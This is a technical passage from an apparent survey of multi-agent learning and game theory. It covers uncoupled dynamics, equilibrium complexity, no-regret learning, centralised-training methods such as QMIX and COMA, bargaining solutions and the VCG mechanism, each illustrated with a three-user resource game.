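The gradient rule is uncoupled, meaning that it uses a user's own payoff formula and everyone's current draws, but not the other users' payoff formulas. Uncoupled rules suit agents who can see what others do but don't know their payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to reach the Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. Their theorem covers smooth rules that depend only on the players' current strategies and would return play to equilibrium at an exponential rate after any small disturbance.

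One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds with its first action earns $a_i$, a number close to 1. Success with the second action earns 1, and failure earns 0. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ takes its first action. Player 3 is indifferent between its two actions when

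$$a_3(1-x_1) = x_1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_1 = \frac{a_3}{1+a_3}.$$

In equilibrium all three players are indifferent between their actions, so player 1's equilibrium probability depends on player 3's payoffs, which an uncoupled rule for player 1 cannot use.

Suppose some uncoupled rule converged in all these games. When $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and only $a_3$ is different, the equilibrium is $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ with $y = a_3/(1+a_3)$, and player 1 must stand still there. Player 1's payoffs are the same as in the game where all three numbers are 1, so it must also stand still at $(y, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ in that game, where the equilibrium is 1/2 for everyone. Varying $a_3$ gives the same result for every $y$ near 1/2, so player 1 never corrects a small error of its own while the others are at 1/2. The same argument applies to players 2 and 3. The matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium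 therefore has only zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. Convergence would require all of them to have negative real parts, which cannot add up to zero.

The three resource users avoid this trap because each user's payoff falls when its own draw is wrong, so the user corrects it. This correction produces the 2s on the diagonal of $M$.

Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who knows that a game belongs to such a family knows something about the other players' payoffs. Adding memory to the rules can also help. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes rules with extra internal variables that let a player anticipate where play is heading. An earlier rule of this type reaches the equilibrium of Hart and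 Mas-Colell's counterexample while remaining uncoupled.

In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can almost surely reach a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no player randomises, if the game has one. This trial-and-error search can take very long. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) shows that when there are many players relative to the number of actions each has, a simple rule almost surely finds such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small share of the games that have one and contain no ties.

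An equilibrium that requires randomised strategies is harder to learn. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) studies players who usually choose the best reply and can come arbitrarily close to always doing so. If a condition called uniform stability holds throughout the equilibrium's neighbourhood, these players can approximate the equilibrium as closely as they like, though getting closer takes longer. If the condition fails at the equilibrium itself, some versions of the players' learning rule become unstable as they approach exact best replies.

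### Dynamics that use everyone's payoffs

Sharing payoff functions removes the obstacle that Hart and Mas-Colell found, but another remains. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) consider any learning rule, even one that uses every player's payoffs, that is deterministic and continuous and never leaves an equilibrium once there. They prove that no such rule converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point in a certain two-player game with three actions each.

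The equilibria of that game form a closed loop. Milionis and colleagues define convergence by a quantity that falls whenever play is away from the loop and is constant along it. The points where this quantity is small form a thin tube around the loop, with a hole in the middle that the full space of strategies does not have. A convergent rule would carry the whole space continuously into the tube while leaving the loop fixed, which is impossible, just as one cannot shrink a rubber disc onto its rim without tearing it.

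The result depends on exact ties in the payoffs, which almost no game has, and on the strong definition of convergence. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows these limits with a trivial rule in which the players choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. The rule converges in every game without such ties, and in a weaker sense in every game. However, the players must find the equilibrium before they start.

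Milionis and colleagues extend their result to a range of games near their example, and to approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. For this they need the stronger assumption that a rule also stays put at every approximate equilibrium. In the longer version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), the allowed gain can be up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Neither result applies to random rules. Players who keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, but may need exponentially many jumps.

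### How hard an equilibrium is to compute

No known method finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time for games in general, so the problem is not known to be tractable in the sense computer scientists use. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for a class of problems called PPAD, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class.

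A maze of one-way paths illustrates the class. Each node has at most one path in and one path out, and a searcher starts at a node with no path in. Following the paths must lead to a node with no path out, so a solution exists. The searcher can explore the maze only through a program that gives the neighbours of any node, and there are $2^k$ nodes, where $k$ is the length of a node's label. With $k=100$ there are about $10^{30}$ nodes, and no known method is guaranteed to reach an end without visiting a huge number of them. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that learning algorithms are unlikely to find equilibria efficiently in general, because a fast learning algorithm would also be a fast way to compute them.

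The difficulty concerns the worst case. Three resource users can solve their game with a line of algebra because its payoffs are highly structured. Communication does not remove the difficulty where it does arise, because it applies equally to a single computer that knows every payoff.

PPAD-hardness alone does not rule out a learning rule that always converges and is easy to compute at each step, because the rule could take exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that no such rule exists unless PPAD is tractable. They prove related results for two families of rules, and for rules with an easily computed measure of progress. They also show that the usual method of proof, which queries the rule as a black box, is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

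### What players can learn in every game

A more modest goal than equilibrium is to do as well as the best fixed action would have done. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the payoff it missed by not taking that action throughout:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{a_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[p_i(a_i,a_{-i}^t)-p_i(a^t)\bigr].$$

Here $a^t$ is the joint action in round $t$. A no-regret rule makes the average regret, $\text{Regret}_i(T)/T$, approach zero or less, whatever the other players do. In regret matching, which is one such rule, the player keeps a running total for each action of how much more it would have earned by playing that action instead of the ones it chose. It then picks each action that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total.

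The best-reply cycle in the resource game does badly by this standard. The other two users draw nothing in half the rounds and a total of 12 in the rest. A user who always drew 3 would have averaged 9, so each user's regret is 27 per round.

If every player follows a no-regret rule, the record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution $\mu$ over joint actions for which

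$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\bigl[p_i(a)-p_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr] \ge 0$$

for every player $i$ and fixed action $a_i'$. In a correlated equilibrium, a player would still obey after hearing its recommendation. Here it only has to prefer following the recommendations to committing to one action in advance. The link with regret is direct. If $\mu$ picks one of the past $T$ rounds at random, each sum above is the average advantage of actual play over $a_i'$, and no regret means that this advantage is not negative. A stricter kind of regret, which asks whether the player should have replaced one particular action with another wherever it occurred, leads to correlated equilibria instead.

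For the three users, no regret is almost enough to reach the Nash equilibrium. Compare each user's payoff in a round with what it would have earned by drawing 3, and add the three differences. The result is

$$\sum_i \bigl[u_i(3,x_{-i})-u_i(x)\bigr] = (X-9)^2.$$

The average of $(X-9)^2$ therefore cannot exceed the sum of the users' average regrets. As regret vanishes, total use stays close to 9 in nearly every round, but individual draws need not settle. Users who rotate among draws of 2, 3 and 4, so that the total is always 9, have an average payoff of 9 each and no regret. They are not in a correlated equilibrium, because a user told to draw 4 would rather draw 3.5.

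For other games, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* by Milionis and colleagues lists results in which the average of play converges as guaranteed, but play itself cycles or is formally chaotic from round to round.

Low regret is also not the same as high payoffs. If all three users always draw 2, each has a regret of 4 per round, because drawing 4 units instead would have raised its payoff by 4. Regret is calculated with the others' past actions held fixed, so it includes the gain from cheating but not the punishment that might have followed. No-regret learners would therefore abandon the repeated agreement, even though a patient user has good reason to keep it.

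### Zero-sum games and potential games

In a two-player zero-sum game, no-regret learning leads the players' average strategies to a Nash equilibrium. Suppose both players have an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$, and player 1's average payoff is $v$. Against player 2's average strategy, no action earns player 1 more than $v+\varepsilon$. Against player 1's average strategy, player 2 cannot push player 1's payoff below $v-\varepsilon$. So when both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching. Under many standard rules, the strategies played in each round keep cycling, but modified gradient methods, such as those that extrapolate from the last step, can make them converge.

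The second favourable family is potential games. In these games a single function $\Phi$ tracks everyone's incentives: when one player changes its action, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The resource game is one, with

$$\Phi = 12X - \sum_i x_i^2 - \sum_{i<j} x_i x_j.$$

When all users draw 2, $\Phi$ is 48. If one user moves to 4, $\Phi$ rises by 4 to 52, matching the rise in that user's payoff from 12 to 16. $\Phi$ reaches its maximum of 54 when each draws 3. Users who each follow the slope of their own payoff unknowingly climb $\Phi$ together, which is why small steps succeed. But $\Phi$ differs from the users' total payoff, which is 36 when each draws 2 and only 27 when each draws 3, so learning in this game converges to overuse.

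In a Markov potential game, when one agent changes its policy, the potential function $\Phi$ changes by as much as that agent's expected discounted reward. Zhang and colleagues point out that a Markov game in which all agents share one reward is a special case, with their shared expected discounted reward as $\Phi$. A game can be a potential game in every state without being a Markov potential game, because actions also affect which states come next. According to Li and colleagues, policy-gradient methods converge reliably in potential games and in two-player zero-sum games.

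When agents share a common reward, they may still converge to an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the best one. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, address this problem for independent learners. Their agents use Q-learning to evaluate the current policies and change those policies on a much slower timescale, so the environment stays nearly constant while each agent learns. Each agent also uses its recent scores to estimate the best result available to it, and keeps exploring when it falls short of that estimate. Play converges in probability to the joint optimum in team problems and in other games where all agents agree on which joint policies are best. A version of the method finds an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, where from any starting point some sequence of improvements by one agent at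 a time leads to an equilibrium.

### Markov games with conflicting rewards

Regret is harder to control in a Markov game, because a different policy would also have led to different states. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) reviews what learners can still achieve. In V-learning, one successful approach, each agent estimates the value of every state and runs a separate no-regret rule in each one. The rule's payoff is the agent's own reward plus the estimated value of the next state. The agent never needs a table of joint actions. If the three users choose whole numbers from 0 to 12, each handles 13 actions per state instead of 2,197 combinations, and still only 13 if more users join.

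V-learning finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium from each agent's own rewards, but the agents need some coordination to play it. The final policy is a mixture of policies from the training history, and the agents must use the same random index to select from it. V-learning also does not guarantee low regret during training.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023) showed that in Markov games with a fixed number of steps, no polynomial-time algorithm can give every independent learner vanishing regret unless PPAD is tractable. Independent play over $T$ episodes produces a mixture of only $T$ joint policies, so a deviating agent can work out from the play so far which policy the others are using. Roughly speaking, the agent can gain from this knowledge unless the others' play is already close to a Nash equilibrium. Finding a mixture that leaves no such gain would therefore give a way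 to compute an approximate Nash equilibrium.

In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues extended both the hardness results and the positive results to discounted games. Their agents share no messages, policies or random numbers. For any fixed discount factor, no polynomial-time algorithm finds coarse correlated equilibria of this kind to high accuracy, assuming that PPAD's central problem takes nearly exponential time. They also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit. In a game of $H$ steps, its error shrinks like $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$ over $T$ episodes. Halving the error bound takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when $H=1$ and about 1,300 times as many when $H=10$. Discounting helps because distant rewards count for little, so the agents can ignore the later steps of the game. The running time is then quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than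 an exponential.

Learning can be faster when these restrictions are relaxed or the game has more structure. *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) gives an algorithm whose error after $T$ rounds shrinks like $\log T/T$ when all agents run it. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to games like the three users', in which an agent's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others'. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of episodes it needs grows with the number of states, the largest number of actions any one agent has, the fifth power of the game's length and $1/\varepsilon^2$, but not exponentially with the number of agents. In November 2026, *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* studied learners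 who observe aggregate feedback but none of the others' individual actions, rewards or policies.

### What each method must observe

A learner that sees only its own rewards has to try an action to find out its payoff. A learner that sees the others' actions and knows its own payoff function can calculate the payoff every action would have given. The resource users fall between these two cases. A user who has drawn a positive amount can infer total use from its own payoff, and can then calculate its regret or the slope of its payoff without seeing anyone else's draw.

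| Method | What each agent observes | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous best replies | Others' last actions, or their total here | No general guarantee; a cycle for the three users |
| Payoff gradient | Its own slope, given the others' current actions | Nash equilibrium for the three users if $\eta<0.5$ |
| Regret matching | What each of its own actions would have paid | Coarse correlated equilibrium, on average |
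| No-regret rules for own rewards | Own actions and rewards | The same, more slowly |
| Independent Q-learning | State, own actions and rewards | No general guarantee |
| Two-timescale Q-learning (Yongacoglu and colleagues) | State, own actions and rewards | Joint optimum when agents agree on the best policies |
| V-learning | State, own actions and rewards; a shared random index afterwards | Coarse correlated equilibrium |
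| Yorulmaz and colleagues' algorithm | State, own actions and rewards | Coarse correlated equilibrium, in quasi-polynomial time |
| Minimax Q-learning | State and both players' actions | Nash equilibrium of two-player zero-sum games |
| Nash Q-learning | State, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards | Nash equilibrium, under restrictive assumptions |

The last two methods are joint-action learners, which keep an estimate for every combination of the agents' actions. This lets them distinguish a change in another agent's behaviour from a change in the game, but the number of estimates grows exponentially with the number of agents. In Nash Q-learning, each agent also estimates the others' values and computes an equilibrium from those estimates in every state. Each agent must therefore observe the others' rewards, which self-interested agents rarely have reason to reveal.

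## Learning with a central controller and complete information

When all agents receive the same reward, none has a reason to conceal it. If a controller can also see the full state and choose everyone's actions, no other learners disturb the environment, and the game becomes a single-agent problem.

### One payoff and one decision-maker

Computer scientists call a Markov game with a common reward a multi-agent Markov decision process, while control theorists call it a Markov team. For a central controller, the joint action $a = (a^1, \dots, a^n)$ is one large action, so the game reduces to the ordinary Markov decision process

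$$(S,\; A^1 \times \cdots \times A^n,\; P,\; R,\; \gamma).$$

The controller can use standard Q-learning, with one estimate for each state and joint action:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{Q}(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \max_{b} \hat{Q}(s',b) - \hat{Q}(s,a)\Bigr).$$

The maximum is over all joint actions $b$. Zhang and colleagues report that the estimates converge to the correct values when there are finitely many states and actions.

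Suppose the three resource users agree to care only about their total payoff, $X(12-X)$, and to each draw a whole number of units from 0 to 12. The controller then has $13^3 = 2{,}197$ joint actions to compare. Payoffs are deterministic, so the controller can learn the whole payoff table by trying each joint action once. The highest payoff, 36, appears 28 times, once for each way of dividing 6 units among three users. The controller picks one of these 28 joint actions and tells each user what to draw.

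The controller's table grows exponentially with the number of agents because it needs an estimate for every joint action in every state. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions, whereas ten independent learners would keep only 50 estimates per state between them. A neural network can replace the table by generalising from similar cases, but the controller would still have to search the joint actions for the best one, both to act and to compute the target of each update.

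If every agent observes the full state, the central controller is not needed after training. Albrecht and colleagues explain that a Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. Each agent can therefore store a copy of that policy, look up the joint action and perform its own part.

### Choosing among several optima

The copies must be identical. If each user has the correct table of joint values but chooses from it separately, all 28 divisions of 6 are tied, so each user might pick the one in which it alone draws 6. Total use would then be 18, the remainder would be −6, and each user would earn $6 \times (-6) = -36$.

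Choosing at random does less harm but still reduces the total payoff. If each user picks one of the 28 divisions at random and draws its own share, total use is 6 on average, with a variance of 9. The expected total payoff is $36 - 9 = 27$, the same as at the Nash equilibrium, even though these users all want the same thing and know every payoff.

A correct value function therefore guarantees a good joint policy only if the optimum is unique or the agents can agree on which optimum to choose. The simplest way to agree is a convention, such as a shared list of joint actions from which everyone takes the first optimal entry. Agents without a convention can learn from one another's past choices. Suppose each user assumes that the others will choose each draw as often as they have so far, and picks the draw that maximises the expected total. If $Y$ is the others' average combined draw, that choice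 is $6 - Y$, or zero if $Y$ exceeds 6. After the failed first round, all three users draw 0 for two rounds. Each has then averaged 2 per round, so $Y$ is 4 and everyone draws 2 from the fourth round on.

Joint-action learners of this type had no formal proof of convergence. According to Zhang and colleagues, optimal adaptive learning was the first method proven to converge for Markov teams. The agents first learn the game, then play a simpler virtual game in each state, where optimal joint actions give a reward of 1 and all others give 0. They respond to samples of recent play until they settle on one optimal joint action.

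Another method, distributed Q-learning, reduces the size of the table as well. Each agent keeps estimates only for its own actions, and each estimate records the best result the action has produced so far. Three users would need 39 entries instead of 2,197. Every draw from 0 to 6 would eventually have an estimate of 36, so the tie remains. But if each user changes its preferred draw only when the group's payoff exceeds its previous best, all three change in the same round and end up with the draws that produced the highest payoff together. This guarantee holds only for games without randomness, since otherwise a lucky result could make a poor action look good permanently.

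### Centralised training with decentralised execution

In many systems, a controller can't choose every action once the agents are at work. *ACPO* (2026) gives power grids and traffic signals as examples. The agents may also see different things, so they can't all look up the same entry in a shared policy. *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, 2021) describes the resulting trade-off between joint policies, which can produce any pattern of behaviour but are hard to divide among agents, and independent policies, which are easy to deploy but less expressive and harder to train.

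Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to cooperative learning. It usually works as follows:

1. The agents act in a simulator or laboratory, each choosing from its own observations.
2. A trainer records the full state, everyone's observations and actions, and the reward.
3. The trainer uses all this information to estimate how good the joint actions were.
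4. It adjusts each agent's policy in the light of those estimates, but the policy still takes only that agent's observations as input.
5. After training, the agents keep their policies and no longer use the central estimates.

The trainer has the same information as a central controller but cannot choose actions after training. The methods differ mainly in how they carry out steps 3 and 4.

### Central critics

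In an actor-critic method, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned value function that the trainer uses to improve it. The critic is needed only during training, so it can take in information that the actor will never have. In MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), agent $i$ has an actor $\mu^i$ that turns its observation $o^i$ into a definite action, and a critic $Q^i$ that sees everyone's actions. The trainer changes the actor's parameters $\theta^i$ in the direction

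$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta^i}\mu^i(o^i)\;\nabla_{a^i}Q^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^n)\right],$$

with $a^i$ set to the actor's current choice. The second factor is the slope of the estimated value in the agent's own action, and the first translates that slope into a change of parameters.

For the three users, a policy is a number $x_i$, and the rule reduces to changing $x_i$ in proportion to the critic's slope. If the critic has learned the total payoff, the slope is $12 - 2X$. When each user draws 3, this slope is −6, so a step size of 0.1 moves everyone to 2.4, then 2.16, and so on towards the optimum of 2. If each critic has learned its own user's payoff, the slope is $12 - X - x_i$, which is zero when each user draws 3, so the users stay at the Nash equilibrium. Whether they reach the optimum therefore depends on which payoff the critics estimate, regardless of how much information the critics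 have.

The gradient also determines which optimum the users reach. The total payoff has the same slope with respect to each user's draw, so all the users change their draws by the same amount. Starting from draws of 5, 3 and 1, they move towards 4, 2 and 0. They avoid the clash of three users each drawing 6 because they all adjust the same existing joint policy, but their final division depends on where they started.

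A common reward makes it hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result. COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) compares the action an agent took with what its policy would have achieved on average, holding the others' actions fixed:

$$Q(s,a) - \sum_{b}\pi^i(b\mid o^i)\,Q\bigl(s,(b,a^{-i})\bigr).$$

Suppose two users draw 2 while the third draws 2 or 4 with equal probability. The total payoff is 36 if the third user draws 2 and 32 if they draw 4, an average of 34. Subtracting this average gives drawing 2 a score of +2 and drawing 4 a score of −2, although both totals are large and positive. Albrecht and colleagues note that high variance and inconsistent estimates often make COMA unstable in practice. The simpler MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) uses a central estimate of the state's value and limits how far each policy changes in one update. *Deep Reinforcement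 Learning* calls it surprisingly competitive.

Albrecht and colleagues describe a theoretical analysis in which a critic needs at least the observation history that its actor uses, and any further information can add noise to the gradient. In practice, extra information sometimes helps, for instance when one agent can see the goal and must learn to signal it to another. Syed and Bai (2025), in *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each critic data only from the agents that can affect the rewards it estimates. They prove that this lowers the total variance of the gradient estimates compared with fully centralised training, without losing accuracy in the value function. The reduction is large when most agents are only loosely connected, but there is none in the resource game, because each agent's draw affects every agent's payoff.

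### Value decomposition

A trainer can also do without separate actors. Value decomposition builds the joint value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ from individual functions $Q_i(h^i,a^i)$, where $h^i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far. Each agent later picks the action with the highest $Q_i$. For this to work, the agents' separate choices must add up to a best joint action:

$$\Bigl(\arg\max_{a^1}Q_1(h^1,a^1),\;\dots,\;\arg\max_{a^n}Q_n(h^n,a^n)\Bigr)\in\arg\max_{a}Q_{\text{tot}}(h,a).$$

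Under the individual-global-max (IGM) property, the agents select the best joint action when each one picks the action with its highest individual value. This reduces the computation needed for training. Ten agents with five actions each can find the best joint action by comparing 50 individual values instead of nearly ten million joint ones.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the individual values, $Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_i Q_i$. QMIX combines them with a neural network that depends on the full state but must be monotonic, meaning that raising any $Q_i$ must raise $Q_{\text{tot}}$. A second network produces the first network's weights and keeps them positive. In both methods, the individually best actions are also jointly best, because raising one agent's value never reduces the total.

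VDN and QMIX differ in the payoffs they can represent. Consider two agents who earn 10 if both choose B and nothing otherwise. QMIX can represent this exactly. VDN uses a sum of one value per agent, and the closest such sum gives 7.5 for (B, B), so the agents still choose correctly but undervalue the result. This error matters if they must first choose between this game and another worth 9. In such a test by Albrecht and colleagues, VDN chose the game worth 9 and QMIX chose the one worth 10.

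Both methods fail in the climbing game, where two agents share the payoff in the table.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **First agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **First agent plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The highest payoff is 11, but choosing A gives a very low payoff if the other agent chooses B. VDN converged to a payoff of 5 and QMIX to 6 when trained on data in which both agents chose actions uniformly at random.

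The resource game is not monotonic either, because how one user's draws rank by group earnings depends on what the other two users draw. If the others draw nothing, the group earns 36 when the remaining user draws 6 and 20 when it draws 2. If the others draw 4 between them, the group earns 20 when the remaining user draws 6 and 36 when it draws 2.

What an additive method learns here depends on how the users explore. Suppose each draws independently and takes $m$ on average. The best additive fit gives every user the value

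$$Q_i(x) = (12-4m)\,x - x^2 + \text{constant},$$

which peaks at $6-2m$. Uniform exploration from 0 to 12 makes $m=6$, and the peak is negative, so each user learns to draw nothing and the group earns nothing. If the users explore around an average of 2, the peak is at 2 and the fit supports the optimum.

Ties between optimal joint actions create another difficulty. Albrecht and colleagues define IGM strictly, so that a joint action is best if and only if each action in it is individually best. The users' exact payoffs cannot meet this condition. Each draw from 0 to 6 belongs to some optimum, so all seven would have to be individually best, and then 6, 6 and 6 would wrongly count as optimal too. Under the weaker condition displayed above, each user can prefer 2 even though there are other optima.

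### Value decomposition in 2025 and 2026

Later methods relax the monotonic constraint. QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value function and fits a sum to it that must be accurate only at the best joint action. In tests by Albrecht and colleagues, it found the payoff of 11 in the climbing game. But the unrestricted function is hard to learn with many agents, and the agents' choices may not match that function before training converges. Weighted QMIX, QPLEX and ResQ correct for the constraint in other ways.

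Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain why these three methods can still go wrong. Training in all three depends on the joint action that the agents currently prefer. For example, weighted QMIX gives full weight to that action and to any that look better, and less weight to the rest. When the preferred action changes, the weights change too, and the values must be refitted. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if the agents still prefer it after refitting.

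| Method | How it builds the joint value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Sum of individual values | Misvalues payoffs that are not additive |
| QMIX | Increasing function of individual values | Fails when an agent's best action depends on the others' |
| QTRAN | Unrestricted function, with a sum fitted to its best joint action | Hard to train with many agents |
| Weighted QMIX | Increasing function, fitted mainly to promising joint actions | The optimum may not be a stable point |
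| QPLEX | Any function that satisfies IGM | Worse joint actions can also be stable points |
| ResQ | Increasing function plus a correction that is never positive | Agents can lose the optimum after finding it |

Their own method works in rounds. Once the agents have settled on a joint action, it replaces every payoff with the gain over that action's payoff and counts losses as zero. Suppose the agents in the climbing game have settled on the joint action that pays 6. The 11 becomes 5, the 7 becomes 1, and everything else becomes 0, including both entries of −30. Even a simple sum fitted to the new table is highest at the optimum. The method did better than the existing ones in predator-prey tasks and StarCraft battles.

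Hu, Cui and colleagues (*Beyond Monotonicity*, 2025) suggest that the monotonicity constraint may be unnecessary. They removed it from QMIX and had the agents usually choose the action that currently looked best and occasionally a random one. This version consistently reached the optimum on a difficult matrix game, whereas QMIX with uniformly random exploration failed with or without the constraint. It also outperformed monotonic methods on larger benchmarks.

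Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than their experiments. They argue that if the values fit every payoff perfectly but lead the agents to a wrong choice, the fit is an unstable saddle point of the training loss. But that loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, so it is never negative, and a perfect fit with zero loss is a minimum. The proof also assumes a single optimal joint action, which the resource game lacks.

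Recent work still uses the older methods. *SACHI* (2026) builds on QMIX and has agents exchange information before they estimate their values. In October 2026, *Learning Who Talks to Whom* applied value decomposition to teams of language-model agents.

### Choosing an objective when payoffs differ

All these methods maximise a single number. If the users have separate payoffs, a controller has to decide how to combine them. This is why, as Zhang and colleagues remarked, a controller simplifies the analysis far less when goals conflict. The controller could aim for an equilibrium instead, but Albrecht and colleagues point out that there may be no way to combine the payoffs so that maximising the result gives an equilibrium.

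Control engineers often use a weighted sum of payoffs, $\sum_i w_i u_i$. For the three users this equals $(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+w_3x_3)(12-X)$. The sum is largest when the user with the highest weight takes the entire draw, whatever its total. Weights of 1.01, 1 and 1 would give the first user 6 units and the others nothing, while with equal weights any division of the 6 units gives the same sum. The effect of the weights also depends on the units of payoff. If the first user reported its payoff in cents instead of euros, its weight would in effect rise a hundredfold.

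The Nash bargaining solution avoids both problems. It maximises $\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$, where $d_i$ is the payoff user $i$ gets if they fail to agree, so changing the units of one user's payoff does not affect the choice. If each user would get 9 without an agreement, they again get 12 each. If the first user would instead get 15, the three would have only $36-15-9-9=3$ to gain from agreeing. They would share this equally and end with 16, 10 and 10, from draws of about 2.67, 1.67 and 1.67. The controller therefore needs to know what each user would get without an agreement, as well as the users' payoffs.

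This solution ignores what smaller groups could achieve. The Shapley value takes them into account. If $v(S)$ is what coalition $S$ can secure, player $i$ receives

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value gives each player the average amount it adds when the players join one by one in a random order. The core contains every division of the total that gives each coalition at least what it could secure alone.

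The core, the Shapley value and the Nash bargaining solution can divide the same gains very differently, as a version of an example in Ray shows. One person owns a left glove, two others own a right glove each, and a matching pair is worth 1. The core gives the whole 1 to the owner of the left glove, because a right-glove owner who received anything could be undercut by the other. The Shapley value gives each person their average contribution over all orders of arrival. The left-glove owner contributes 1 unless they arrive first, so they get 2/3 and the others get 1/6 each. If everyone gets nothing when talks fail, the Nash bargaining solution gives each person 1/3. The core division is the most unequal of the three, but it is the only one that leaves no pair with a reason to break away.

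### What a departing user can claim

The three resource users are identical, so the Shapley value gives them 12 each. Whether that division is in the core depends on what a user expects to get by leaving, which depends on how the other two would respond.

| The other two users | One user can claim | A pair can claim | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the resource | 0 | 0 | Any division of 36 without negative payoffs |
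| Split up and act separately | 9 | 16 | Any division of 36 with at least 9 each |
| Act as one | 16 | 16 | Empty |

In the first row, a pair faces a single outsider who draws all 12. In the other rows, the outsider and the pair play their best replies and earn 16 each.

The core is empty in the last row because three claims of 16 add up to 48, and only 36 is available. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem generalises this check. Imagine that each player divides one unit of time among coalitions, and that each coalition earns its worth in proportion to the time its members spend in it together. The core is non-empty exactly when no such timetable earns more than the full group. Ray shows that for identical players the theorem reduces to

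$$\frac{v(n)}{n}\ge\frac{v(s)}{s}$$

for every coalition size $s$. The full group of users earns 12 per member. A pair earns at most 8 per member, so only the single user's claim of 0, 9 or 16 matters. By the same test, three voters who share a prize by majority rule have an empty core, since any two of them can take it all.

Under Ray and Vohra's reasoning, the credible claim in this game is 9, so equal shares are stable. With larger groups or other payoffs, there may be no division that every coalition accepts, however much information the controller has.

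### Private payoffs and misreporting

A controller that can't dictate the draws can try to change the users' incentives. *Coalitional Control* (Fele, Maestre and Camacho, 2017) notes that controllers that share full information but have conflicting objectives may still end in an unstable Nash equilibrium, and suggests that a supervisor could use rewards to bring their interests closer together. In the resource game, a fee of 4 per unit is enough to lower each user's equilibrium draw from 3 to 2, because the user's payoff becomes $x_i(8-X)$. If the controller also pays each user a fixed 8, each ends with 12.

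The controller must know the payoffs to set that fee. If only the users know them, they may have a reason to lie. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a user who falsely claimed an alternative worth 15 would raise its payoff from 12 to 16. If the controller instead maximized the simple sum of payoffs, it would give the whole resource to whoever claimed to value it most.

Mechanism design is the study of rules that work even when people report in their own interest. The best-known solution here is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. The controller asks each user for its payoff function, chooses the draws $x^*$ that maximise the sum of the reported functions $\hat{u}_j$, and charges user $i$

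$$t_i=\max_x\sum_{j\ne i}\hat{u}_j(x)-\sum_{j\ne i}\hat{u}_j(x^*).$$

This is the loss that user $i$ causes the others. The first term does not depend on user $i$'s report. Apart from that fixed amount, the user's net payoff is its own true payoff plus the others' reported payoffs, and the controller maximises this sum if user $i$ reports honestly. Honest reporting is therefore optimal for user $i$, whatever the others report.

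Suppose the users value the original payoff at 3, 2 and 1 per unit. The sum is largest when the first user draws all 6 and gets $3\times36=108$. Without the first user, the second could have had 72, so the first user pays 72 and keeps 36. If the second user pretended to value the payoff at 4, it would win the resource and gain 72 but pay 108.

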